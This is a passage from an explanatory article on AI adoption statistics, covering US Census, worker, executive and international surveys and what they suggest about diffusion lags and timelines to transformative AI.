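# What AI Adoption Statistics Show About Timelines to Transformative AI

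## What adoption, diffusion and timelines mean

AI adoption statistics measure how many firms and workers use artificial intelligence, how much they use it and what they spend on it. Statistical agencies, central banks, consultancies, payment firms and AI developers all publish them. Economists mostly use them to look for early signs of productivity gains or job losses. Forecasters also use them as evidence about when AI might change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

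The published figures differ widely, even for one country and one season. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares three US surveys from late 2025. In one, 18% of firms used AI; in another, 41% of workers used generative AI (which produces text or images on request) for their jobs; in the third, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce. The 18% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the US Census Bureau asks firms about AI use every two weeks, and that figure has changed little since. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, and TechInformed, a trade publication, reported a Bureau of Economic Analysis figure of just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

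Each of the three headline numbers is an adoption rate, which is the share of firms or workers that report, or show, any use of AI in a stated period. The numbers can all be right because they measure different things. Forecasters want to know about later steps between a working model and a changed economy.

### Four stages from model to effect

Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, about a paper he wrote with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, divides that road into four stages and pairs each with the kind of evidence that measures it. The table follows his pairing, adds two measures at the third stage, and uses an invented insurance company as the example.

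| Stage | At the insurer | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A model can do a task | In a test, a language model reads claim letters and drafts sound decisions | Benchmarks (standard tests of models) |
| 2. A product offers it | A software firm sells a claims tool that connects the model to the insurer's files | Uplift studies (comparisons of people's work with and without the tool) |
| 3. A firm or worker uses it | Some claims handlers open the tool during the week | Surveys, payment records, model traffic |
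| 4. Firms reorganise work around it | The insurer drops the second reading of simple claims, retrains staff and settles who answers for errors | Economic indicators such as productivity and employment |

Model traffic is the record of messages, tokens or requests that users send to an AI developer's systems. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, that developers use to measure and bill use. A developer can tell from traffic how heavily people use a model, but a burst of requests from the insurer looks much the same whether or not it has changed how it settles claims.

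A high reading at one stage guarantees little about the next. Narayanan illustrates the first gap with the bar exam. A model can pass it, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so the score doesn't show whether a legal product built on that model would help anyone. The gap between the third and fourth stages appears in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, which summarizes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the businesses reported using AI, but the effects on employment and productivity remained small.

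Firms and workers don't always move through the third stage together. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that draws on an AI supplement to the BTOS, found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while 23% had workers who used it for their tasks. Some workers had evidently started using AI before their employers formally adopted it, while other firms had adopted it for some function without workers using it in their tasks.

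Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes in work that make it useful, so it covers the third and fourth stages. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, uses the word only for the fourth stage, the changes to processes, organisational structures, laws and norms. Under either definition, diffusion requires more than access. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) complain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that claims of rapid adoption are often based only on deployment. A developer can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but that does not tell us how many of them use it, for how long, or for what.

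The diffusion lag is the time between a capability becoming available and its wide productive use. If a model that can handle routine claims appears in 2025, and most insurers have rebuilt their claims offices around such models by 2037, the lag is twelve years. Surveys might show that most insurers had already adopted the models by 2029. An adoption rate can therefore pass 50% long before the lag ends.

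### Breadth, depth and weighting

Breadth of adoption, which economists call the extensive margin, is how many firms or workers use AI at all. Depth of use, the intensive margin, is how much each adopter uses it, measured in hours, tasks, tokens or spending.

An invented economy of ten firms and 1,000 workers shows how much these measures can differ. One large firm has 730 employees, and nine small firms have 30 each. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI. In those two firms, 400 people use it, each for one hour of a 40-hour week.

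A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally, whatever its size, and here it is 20%. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its employees, and since the two adopters employ 760 of the 1,000 workers, it is 76%. A survey of the workers themselves would find 40%. AI accounts for 1% of all hours worked. Now let this economy change in one of two ways:

| | Firm-weighted rate | Employment-weighted rate | Workers who use AI | Share of work hours |
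|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 76% | 40% | 1% |
| Three more small firms adopt, with one user each | 50% | 85% | 40.3% | 1% |
| No new adopters, but each of the 400 users goes from one hour a week to ten | 20% | 76% | 40% | 10% |

In the second row, the firm-weighted adoption rate more than doubles, but the work hardly changes. In the third, all three adoption rates stay the same even though AI use grows tenfold. Someone who saw only the adoption rates would misjudge both cases.

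The American economy is lopsided in the same way. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56% of employment. Weighting by employment explains only part of the spread in the headline numbers, though. In the Census working paper, it raised the survey's rate from 18% to 32%, still far short of 78%. The rest of the spread must come from differences in the samples, the questions and the respondents.

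AI use is much broader than it is deep in the data so far. In the November 2025 worker survey that Allen cites, 41% used generative AI for their jobs, and 12% had used it daily in the previous week. In the executive survey of the same month, 35% of respondents reported up to one hour of AI use a week, the most common answer. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Narayanan gave an earlier estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it.

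A broad rate can also mix trivial uses with serious ones. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, including some who used it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was about 12% in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

### Why adoption follows an S-curve

The share of firms using a new technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Few firms adopt early because the product is rough and expensive, their staff don't know how to use it, and they have no other firms' experience to learn from. Each adoption then makes the next one easier, as competitors see results, workers take their skills to new employers, and suppliers improve the product as their sales grow. Later, adoption slows because fewer firms are left to adopt,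 and those tend to have the least to gain or the most to reorganise.

The shape of the curve makes a single adoption figure hard to interpret. A 20% adoption rate could be near the bottom of a curve that will climb to 90%, or well up one that will level off at 30%. Early surges also mislead. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which many people took as proof of unprecedented diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later, and they attribute the early surge to curious people who will try anything with enough buzz.

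But adoption that is slowing may not be near its ceiling, because the technology may improve. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to score firms' use of AI, treats the adoption of electricity and computing as a series of overlapping curves, in which each wave of new capability began before firms had fully adopted the last. A plateau in AI adoption may likewise be the top of one wave, with another to follow. The usual S-curve also tracks only how many firms use a technology, so even when nearly all of them do, how much they use it may still have most of its growth ahead.

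### Two meanings of transformative AI

Broadly, transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Authors define it more precisely in two ways, and adoption statistics are relevant to each in quite different ways.

The first kind of definition is based on AI's effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under the researchers' direction, traces the term to the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky. In 2016 he defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal want their profession to prepare for such a change. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their threshold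 is total-factor productivity (the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) growing at three to five times its historical rate or more.

The second kind of definition is based on what the system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, also by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, offers as one description a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic. It explains the phrase as meaning millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains and work 10 to 100 times faster. It also summarises a model in which firms underuse such geniuses at first, because geniuses are most valuable for non-routine problems and managers have designed most workflows so that such problems never need solving. So AI could be transformative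 by capability for some years before it was transformative by effect.

A capability timeline is an estimate of when AI systems able to have transformative effects will exist. An impact timeline is an estimate of when those effects will occur in the economy. Suppose a forecaster expects AI that can do any office job as well as a skilled person in 2031, and expects productivity growth to reach four times its historical rate in 2050. Her short capability timeline is consistent with her long impact timeline because she expects firms to need about nineteen years to make full use of the AI they can buy. Sarma and colleagues cite a comparable lag for electricity, with two to four decades between its first adoption in US manufacturing and sector-wide productivity gains. They add that the comparison may not hold for software, which spreads through the internet and needs no new factory.

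Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists typically forecast capability and economists typically forecast economic change, so some of their apparent disagreements are about different events. People also mix the two kinds of forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord discusses when AI will have "truly transformative effects on the world". His own forecast, which has a median of 2038, is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong (a capability) and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress (an effect).

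The confusion is clearest in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran in autumn 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a 69-year gap for nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. One possibility they raise is that some respondents considered adoption when answering the occupations question, despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe that question as one that requires economic deployment.

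### What slow uptake could mean

Slow adoption matters directly for an impact timeline because the effects cannot arrive before the use that produces them. It matters for a capability timeline only if low use is evidence of what the systems can do, and it may not be. The forecaster above and a second one, who expects the same capability in 2048 and the same impact in 2050, would both predict that a survey in 2036 will find AI doing a small part of office work. The first would attribute this to friction, meaning anything other than a system's own limits that delays its use, such as reorganisation, regulation, procurement or habit. The second would attribute it to missing capability, meaning something the job requires that current AI systems cannot do reliably.

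Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on friction to explain why they expect slow economic effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. They warn readers not to count a disappointing new model as support for their view. One of their examples fits the friction explanation well. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Use rose sharply with GPT-5, which came with a switcher that chose the model automatically. The earlier low figure was weak evidence about what thinking models could do, since they had been available all along to anyone who picked them from a menu. However, this example covers only one feature of one product, and having to pick a model from a menu is a much smaller obstacle than those in a claims office.

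By contrast, Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable AI systems could shorten the whole process by helping with their own deployment. If so, a long period of slow adoption would be some evidence that such systems do not yet exist.

The adoption rate alone cannot show whether slow uptake reflects the technology or its users. An insurer whose lawyers have not yet approved an AI claims tool and an insurer whose staff gave up on it because it kept inventing policy clauses will both tell the Census Bureau that they do not use AI. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence about why firms don't use AI, which the survey form leaves out.

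## How government surveys count firms that use AI

The Census Bureau asks US businesses about AI in a survey it sends out all year round. The survey has 24 questions, takes about nine minutes to fill in, and also covers staff, prices and demand. Allen considers the results the best source for the share of US businesses that have adopted AI.

### How the US survey works

The Bureau starts from its register of American businesses. It keeps those that have employees and at least $1,000 in receipts, and leaves out farms, railroads, public administration, religious organisations and a few other groups. The count therefore excludes self-employed people with no employees, even if they use AI.

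The Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses from this list every year. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau takes the same percentage of firms from nearly every combination of sector and state, then splits the sample into six panels of roughly 200,000. A different panel answers every two weeks, so each firm gets a form every 12 weeks, for a total of four or five before the Bureau replaces the whole sample.

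The survey is voluntary, and most firms do not respond. Allen counts about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a response rate of around 10% for the winter of 2025–26.

The Bureau weights the replies it receives to make up for the missing ones. If one in ten of the smallest firms in Ohio replies, each reply counts for ten firms. The Bureau adjusts first by state and size, then by sector and size, so software firms don't count too heavily in the national rate just because restaurants reply less often. But weights can't correct for differences between firms of the same size, state and sector. Small Ohio firms that are comfortable with software, for example, may be more likely both to use AI and to fill in an online form. The published rate would then be too high, and the margin of error wouldn't include this bias because it covers only sampling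 error.

Two of the questions are about AI, one on use in the last two weeks and the other on expected use in the next six months. Firms can answer "yes", "no" or "do not know". The adoption rate is the weighted share of "yes" among all answers, including "do not know". About 10% to 11% of respondents chose "do not know" in late 2025. If the Bureau left them out, a rate of 18% would become 20%.

Small changes between rounds mean little. With 20,000 replies, a rate of 20% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point even in a simple random sample, and weighting widens it. The panels also differ. The rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in early February 2026 and from 19.8% to 19.5% in early May, but both lower figures came from the same panel, which probably contains fewer AI users than the other five. That panel's own rate rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 17.5% in February and 19.5%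 in May. Analysts usually average several rounds for this reason. Allen averages four, and an average of six covers every panel once.

### The change of wording in November 2025

From September 2023, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms about current use with the question "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" It gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The Bureau says it limited the question to producing goods or services to separate AI use in production from simple tasks like drafting emails.

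On 17 November 2025 the Bureau replaced that phrase with "in any of its business functions". The same day it began its second AI supplement, a temporary set of extra questions like the one it ran in the winter of 2023–24. The new supplement covered 15 functions, including finance, marketing and human resources, and the broader wording brought the regular question into line with it. The supplement's results suggest that the old wording had missed much of firms' AI use, since AI-using firms named sales and marketing most often and production was among the functions least likely to involve AI.

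The measured rate jumped from about 10% to about 17% when the Bureau reworded its question. Allen reports that the old rate grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from roughly 5.7% to 9.6%. The first round with the new wording gave 17.3%. A gap of three rounds separates the two figures, because the federal government shut down in October and the Bureau stopped collecting data until mid-November. The Bureau never ran the two questions side by side, so one series can't be converted exactly into the other. But the old rate had been rising by about a third of a point a month, so real growth during the gap probably explains less than one point of the jump, and the new wording explains most of the rest.

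The size of the jump depended on the industry. Allen finds that the rate rose by 47% (10.6 points) in professional services and by 159% (7.5 points) in manufacturing, which implies increases from about 23% to 33% and from about 5% to 12%. A likely reason is that a law firm that drafts contracts with AI is producing a service, so it could already say yes to the old question, while a furniture maker that uses AI only for advertising could not. The old series therefore overstated how far manufacturing lagged behind professional services in relative terms.

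The Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey asked firms about specific technologies, including machine learning and machine vision. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of them, or about 18% when weighted by employment. The first BTOS rate, five years later and after the release of ChatGPT, was 3.7%. The lower rate is far more likely to be due to the narrower BTOS question, which counted only use in production within a two-week window, than to a drop of more than a third in AI use over the years in which generative AI arrived.

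### The series since September 2023

The table shows the share of US employer businesses that answered yes. The first figure comes from Tabarrok (2026), *AI and Employment*, and the second from Schneider (2024), *Companies using AI have nearly doubled*. The next two follow from Allen's growth rate. The rest come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page where Kent Applied, a healthcare AI consultancy, republishes the Bureau's results.

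| Period asked about | Firms using AI | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | "in producing goods or services" |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | same |
| September 2024 | about 5.7% | same |
| September 2025 | about 9.6% | same |
| **Break in the series** | | |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | 17.3% | "in any of its business functions" |
| to 11 January 2026 | 18.2% | same |
| to 8 March 2026 | 18.9% | same |
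| to 3 May 2026 | 19.5% | same |
| to 28 June 2026 | 21.7% | same |
| to 6 September 2026 | 23.8% | same |
| to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | same |
| **Break in the series** | | |
| to 18 October 2026 | 24.2% | any business function, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" |
| to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | same |

The rate stayed near 18% through the winter and then rose about six points between March and October. Averaged in groups of six rounds, so that each panel counts once, the rates were 17.9%, 18.9%, 20.8% and 23.3%. The gains between averages grew from 1.0 to 1.9 to 2.5 points, so adoption was speeding up. On a simple S-curve, the gains in points keep growing until adoption is halfway to its ceiling. If AI is following such a curve, the ceiling for this measure is probably well above 25%. However, three gains are weak evidence, and the Bureau replaced its sample in late July, just before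 the period covered by the last average.

The second break in the table results from a presidential order. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the Bureau reworded its question for the round that it began collecting on 19 October. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new text, which asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The Bureau also replaced the technical terms it had given as examples with uses such as marketing, coding, pricing and customer service. Some respondents may recognise their own work in those uses and answer yes for the first time, while the new name may confuse others.

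In the first round with the new name, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9%. Nobody has established that the new name caused these changes, and the Bureau has not explained them. The share answering "yes" fell slightly, from 24.6% to 24.2%, but this is poor evidence that any firms gave up AI, because among firms that answered "yes" or "no", the share using it rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

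The 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November is therefore only roughly comparable with the summer figures. The Bureau released another round on 3 December, but Newsroom America's announcement of it, *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026), does not include an AI rate.

### Large firms, small firms and sectors

In autumn 2025 some commentators thought AI adoption had stalled, largely because of BTOS figures for large firms. In September Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart showing that adoption had fallen from about 14% to 12% among companies with 250 or more employees. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted rate had dropped by one percentage point to 11%, and called demand for the technology "surprisingly flimsy".

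Those conclusions relied on very few firms. Allen found that only 2.2% of responses come from companies with 250 or more employees, or about 440 per round. At an adoption rate of 12%, a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of around 2.5 percentage points. Weighting by employment magnifies the problem because it gives these few hundred responses more than half of the total weight. The Bureau had also switched to a new sample in mid-July 2025, shortly before the dip appeared. Averaging several rounds, as Apollo did, reduces the noise but can't remove any effect of the new sample.

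The later data don't support a lasting decline. Willison updated Apollo's chart, using an AI model to process the Bureau's file. Under the wording introduced in November 2025, the share of large firms using AI rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October. The October figure is a six-round average, so one odd panel affects it much less than it would a single round's figure.

Over the same period, the rate was 33.5% for firms with 100 to 249 employees and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. Every smaller group was between 21% and 24%. Firms with one to four employees, the smallest group, had a rate of 23.3%, slightly above the 21.1% for firms with five to nine. The Census working paper describes this pattern as J-shaped. Large firms have higher rates partly because a firm can answer yes if even one employee uses AI, and a firm with thousands of employees is more likely to have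 one who does. For the smallest firms, Allen points to research finding that younger businesses, which also tend to be small, are active users.

The national adoption rate mostly reflects very small firms, because 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. Companies with 250 or more employees are so few that the rate would rise by only about half a percentage point if all of them adopted AI. The breakdown by firm size therefore gives forecasters a better measure of adoption among large employers than the national rate does.

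AI use varies as much by sector as by firm size. In the survey round ending 3 May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 39.7% of firms in the information sector (which includes software and publishing) used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. According to Allen, the rates at the end of 2025 were 33% in professional services, 13% in wholesale trade, and 8% in hotels and restaurants. Kent Applied reports that health care and social assistance had reached 27.6% by early October 2026, three percentage points above the national rate. Within that sector, nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

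### What firms expect and what they then do

The second AI question is whether firms expect to use AI during the next six months. Comparing the share that say yes with the share using AI six months later shows how well firms as a group predict their own adoption.

| When firms answered | Share expecting to use AI | Share using AI about six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 6.6% | about 5.7% |
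| Start of 2025 | about 9% | about 9% |
| End of 2025 | over 20% | 20.6% to 21.7% |
| Spring 2026 | about 22% | 23.8% to 24.6% |

BNN Bloomberg's *AI use by U.S. businesses small but growing rapidly* reported that the Census Bureau expected 6.6% of businesses to be using AI in early autumn 2024. Actual use was almost one percentage point lower. The following year, Allen found that use at the end of June matched the plans firms had reported in January. By autumn 2026, use was about two percentage points higher than the Census researchers had projected in the spring.

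Firms have thus gone from slightly overestimating their future AI use to slightly underestimating it. Four comparisons can't establish a trend, but they make it hard to dismiss the answers as hype, since firms merely repeating what they had read about AI should have kept overestimating. Expectations also rose before at least one acceleration in use. EIG (the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation) noted that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024. Actual use didn't begin to rise faster until the start of 2025.

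A close match between the expected and actual rates doesn't mean that the firms that planned to adopt AI did so. If 4% of firms planned to adopt and never did, while another 4% adopted without planning to, the two rates would match even though 8% of firms had predicted their own use wrongly. The two questions also cover different lengths of time. A firm that uses a chatbot once a quarter can truthfully expect to use AI in the next six months and still answer no about most two-week periods. Expected use should therefore be slightly higher than measured use even when firms' habits don't change, which makes the 2026 shortfall in expectations more striking.

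Six months is a very short horizon for a timeline forecast. The question helps predict the next few rounds of the survey, but it is little help in predicting whether the rate will level off at 40% or at 90%.

### Official counts outside the United States

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes an annual AI adoption rate. National statistical offices collect the data from enterprises with 10 or more employees. They give each firm a list of AI technologies, such as software that analyses written text, recognises speech or images, or learns from data, and ask which ones it uses. A firm that uses any of them counts as an adopter. The EU rate rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, when Denmark had the highest national rate at 42%.

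The European survey excludes firms with fewer than 10 employees, which make up well over half of the firms in the American BTOS. The two surveys also word their questions differently. The similar headline rates in late 2025, 20% in the EU and 18% in the US, therefore don't show that AI adoption had reached the same level in both economies.

AI adoption also varies widely by firm size elsewhere. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that an average of 20.3% of firms in its member countries used AI in 2025, compared with 52.1% of those with 250 or more employees, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). By comparison, 54.6% of firms used cloud computing. The OECD expects that, without stronger government support for adoption, AI use will pass 80% among large firms by the end of the decade and reach about 45% among all firms.

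Britain's Office for National Statistics also uses a list, asking firms in its fortnightly business survey which of several AI technologies they currently use. In late September 2025, about 23% named at least one, up from 9% two years earlier. Statistics Canada stayed closer to the original American wording, asking whether a business has used AI in producing goods or delivering services over the last 12 months. In the second quarter of 2025, 12.2% said yes, twice the share of a year earlier.

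Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority surveys firms about their use of digital technology and reports AI adoption separately by firm size. Between 2023 and 2024, adoption rose from 4.2% to 14.5% among small and medium-sized firms and from 44% to 62.5% among larger ones. A single national rate would depend largely on how the agency weighted the two groups. It would be near the bottom of the rates in this section if every firm counted equally, and much closer to the top if firms were weighted by employment.

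## Surveys of workers, executives and consultancy panels

Statistical agencies mostly ask firms about AI. Economists and polling companies survey workers, while central banks and consultancies survey executives. These worker and executive surveys mostly find higher adoption rates than the Census Bureau does, and the reliability of each depends a good deal on how it recruited respondents.

### American workers

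The estimate that 41% of American workers use generative AI for their jobs comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020 and added questions about generative AI in August 2024. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 5,000 people respond each quarter, all from a panel run by Qualtrics, a commercial survey company. Around 15 million people have signed up for this panel. Each completed survey costs $5.50, of which the respondent receives 30% to 50%.

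People who join a panel like this are not a random sample of the population, so Qualtrics targets its invitations to make respondents resemble the country in sex, age, race, education, marital status, household income and region. The economists then weight the answers to match the government's monthly household survey of employment, including its mix of occupations. As in the Census Bureau's survey, the weights can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how willing people are to try new software.

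Bick and colleagues have some evidence that this bias is small. Their survey matches official ones on hours worked, earnings, job tenure and working from home, although they did not target any of these when sampling. Their estimate of ChatGPT use was also close to one from a survey of randomly chosen home addresses that included people without internet access.

In the questionnaire, people with jobs get a short definition of generative AI and then answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question sets no time period or minimum amount of use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the rate at 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, the newest figure in their series.

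Since August 2025 the survey has also asked about particular tasks. The government's occupational database lists 2,040 work activities, too many to ask each person about, so respondents give their occupation and see its ten most important activities. They mark the ones they do, and then the ones they use generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but the rate passed 70% in only one out of six. No task had a usage rate above 70% among the workers who do it. The national figure therefore reflects use spread across many occupations, rather than a few where nearly everyone uses AI. People doing very similar work often differ in whether they use it.

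Gallup, a polling company, recruits its panel by random sampling, which largely avoids the problem of people signing themselves up. Its surveys are also much bigger. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 23,717 employees took part in February 2026. Gallup surveys adults of any age who work full time or part time for an organisation. It asks how often they use AI in their role, and counts anyone who uses it at least a few times a year as a user. Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the share of users at 53% for August 2026, with 32% using AI a few times a week or more.

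The table compares the two surveys by quarter. The earlier Gallup figures come from Kemp for 2025 and from *Employee-leader AI use gap persists* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) for the last quarter of that year. Those for the second quarter of 2026 come from *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026).

| Quarter | Real-Time Population Survey: generative AI for the job | Gallup: any AI, a few times a year or more |
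|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | 40% |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% | 45% |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% | 46% |
| Q1 2026 | 43.4% | 50% |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2% | 52% |
| Q3 2026 | | 53% |

Gallup's rate is five to eight points higher than the Real-Time Population Survey's throughout, but the two surveys agree fairly well on growth. Their rates rose by 10 and 12 points over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Since the surveys recruit in different ways, a quirk of one panel is unlikely to explain the increase. Changes over a single quarter are less reliable, because only about 3,500 respondents in each wave of the Real-Time Population Survey have jobs. Even a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, and the margin for a change between two waves would be wider. The 1.8-point gain in the latest quarter could therefore be noise, but the ten-point gain over the year is too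 large to be.

A third survey shows how much an adoption rate can depend on the panel. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the question "Do you use generative AI for your job?" word for word, but drew its respondents at random from the panel of another company, Dynata. The panel's members are volunteers, so the respondents are not a random sample of workers. The survey covered 25,146 people, including some over 65, in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026, and the results were weighted to match the workforce.

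Hartley and colleagues put adoption at about 30% by the end of the first quarter of 2025 and in the mid-to-high 30s at the end of the year. The second figure is a few points below the 40.7% that Bick and colleagues found with the same question. Hartley and colleagues also measured a fall in late 2025 that neither of the other surveys shows.

### Workers in Korea and Europe

Hartley and colleagues ran comparable surveys in other rich countries in 2025. Fewer than 25% of workers used generative AI in Italy, Canada and Japan, compared with about 40% or more in Ireland, Britain and Australia.

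South Korea's rate appears higher still. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), Suh and Oh, two economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 workers aged 15 to 64 between 19 May and 17 June 2025. They used a web panel with quotas for occupation, age and gender. To get enough answers from small occupations, they allotted interviews in proportion to the square root of each occupation's size, so an occupation with 100 times as many workers as another got only ten times as many interviews. They then weighted the answers to restore the true proportions.

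Suh and Oh found that 51.8% of Korean workers had ever used generative AI for work, but only 37.4% had done so in the previous week. The weekly figure is better for comparison with the United States, where Allen reports that in November 2025, 35.2% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week, up 8.9 points in a year. Korean workers were probably ahead in mid-2025, but by less than the headline rates suggest.

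In 2024, interviewers for the European Working Conditions Survey, which an EU agency runs, spoke face to face with about 36,600 randomly chosen workers in 35 countries, rather than using an online panel. They asked whether people used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", giving ChatGPT and Midjourney among the examples. Henseke (2026) reports in *From Exposure to Adoption* that 12% said yes, with national rates ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

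Henseke then checked the workers' answers against what firms had told Eurostat. He compared the share of workers using AI with the share of enterprises using it in 303 cells, each covering one industry in one country, such as Danish manufacturing. The correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the cells lay exactly on a rising straight line. Squaring it gives 0.74, so differences in one rate account for about three quarters of the variation in the other. The worker and firm surveys therefore largely agree on which industries and countries are ahead.

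The correlation doesn't show that either rate is accurate, since doubling every worker rate wouldn't change it. Henseke did find similar levels in the EU, where 13.8% of employees in comparable organisations used AI and 13.5% of enterprises did. But worker and firm rates measure different things, so the match is partly luck.

Most of these interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so the 12% figure is a poor guide to Europe in late 2026. Henseke calculates from Eurostat's 2025 household survey that roughly 15% of Europeans aged 16 to 74 used generative AI for work. That age group includes people without jobs, so the share among workers must have been higher. A telephone survey in 2024 and 2025 found that 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools", a broader category than generative AI, in the previous 12 months.

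### Executives who report for their firms

Central banks ask executives every month about sales, prices and hiring, and some have added questions about AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) argues that senior executives have the best view of how AI will affect their own firms in the next few years. But real executives are hard to reach, and the paper cites research showing that as many as 80% of respondents can be impostors in paid online surveys of narrow groups such as executives.

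The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta avoids this in its Survey of Business Uncertainty by not paying respondents and by checking who they are. Its recruiters find executives through public and commercial sources, then telephone them to confirm their position and company. About 70% of respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. These checks show that the respondents are genuine, but executives who agree to take part may still differ from those who decline. The panel does match American firms reasonably well by industry and region. Yotzov and colleagues also report that the survey answers track national statistics closely, but that comparison covers only answers about business in general, because there are no official figures for checking what executives say about AI.

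In November 2025 the Atlanta Fed asked whether firms used any of seven categories of AI: autonomous vehicles, robotics, data processing with machine learning, image processing with machine learning, text generation with large language models, visual content creation, and "other". Allen counts 1,032 responses. Firms using at least one category employed the 78% of the workforce already mentioned, and firms using language models employed 54%. The 24-point difference represents workers at firms that used some other kind of AI but no language model, as a factory with AI-guided robots might.

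The Atlanta Fed also publishes rates that count each responding firm equally, 69.4% for any AI and 46.4% for language models. But the sample overrepresents large companies. Those with 250 or more employees made up 27.4% of the sample, compared with 0.9% of American firms, while those with fewer than 50 made up 38.2%, compared with 95%. So neither the 78% nor the 69.4% describes the typical American business. Allen treats the 78% as a good upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work.

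Gallup asks employees whether their organisation has integrated AI tools to improve its practices. By Kemp's figures, 38% said yes in the last quarter of 2025, when answers from executives surveyed by the Atlanta Fed implied 78%. Both figures estimate the share of workers whose employer has adopted AI. Gallup's may be lower partly because integration is a stricter standard than any use, and because about one in five employees did not know. By August 2026 Gallup's figure had reached 49%.

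Yotzov and colleagues combined the Atlanta Fed's survey with three similar ones abroad.

| Country | Survey and organiser | How firms enter the panel | When it asked about AI | Responses |
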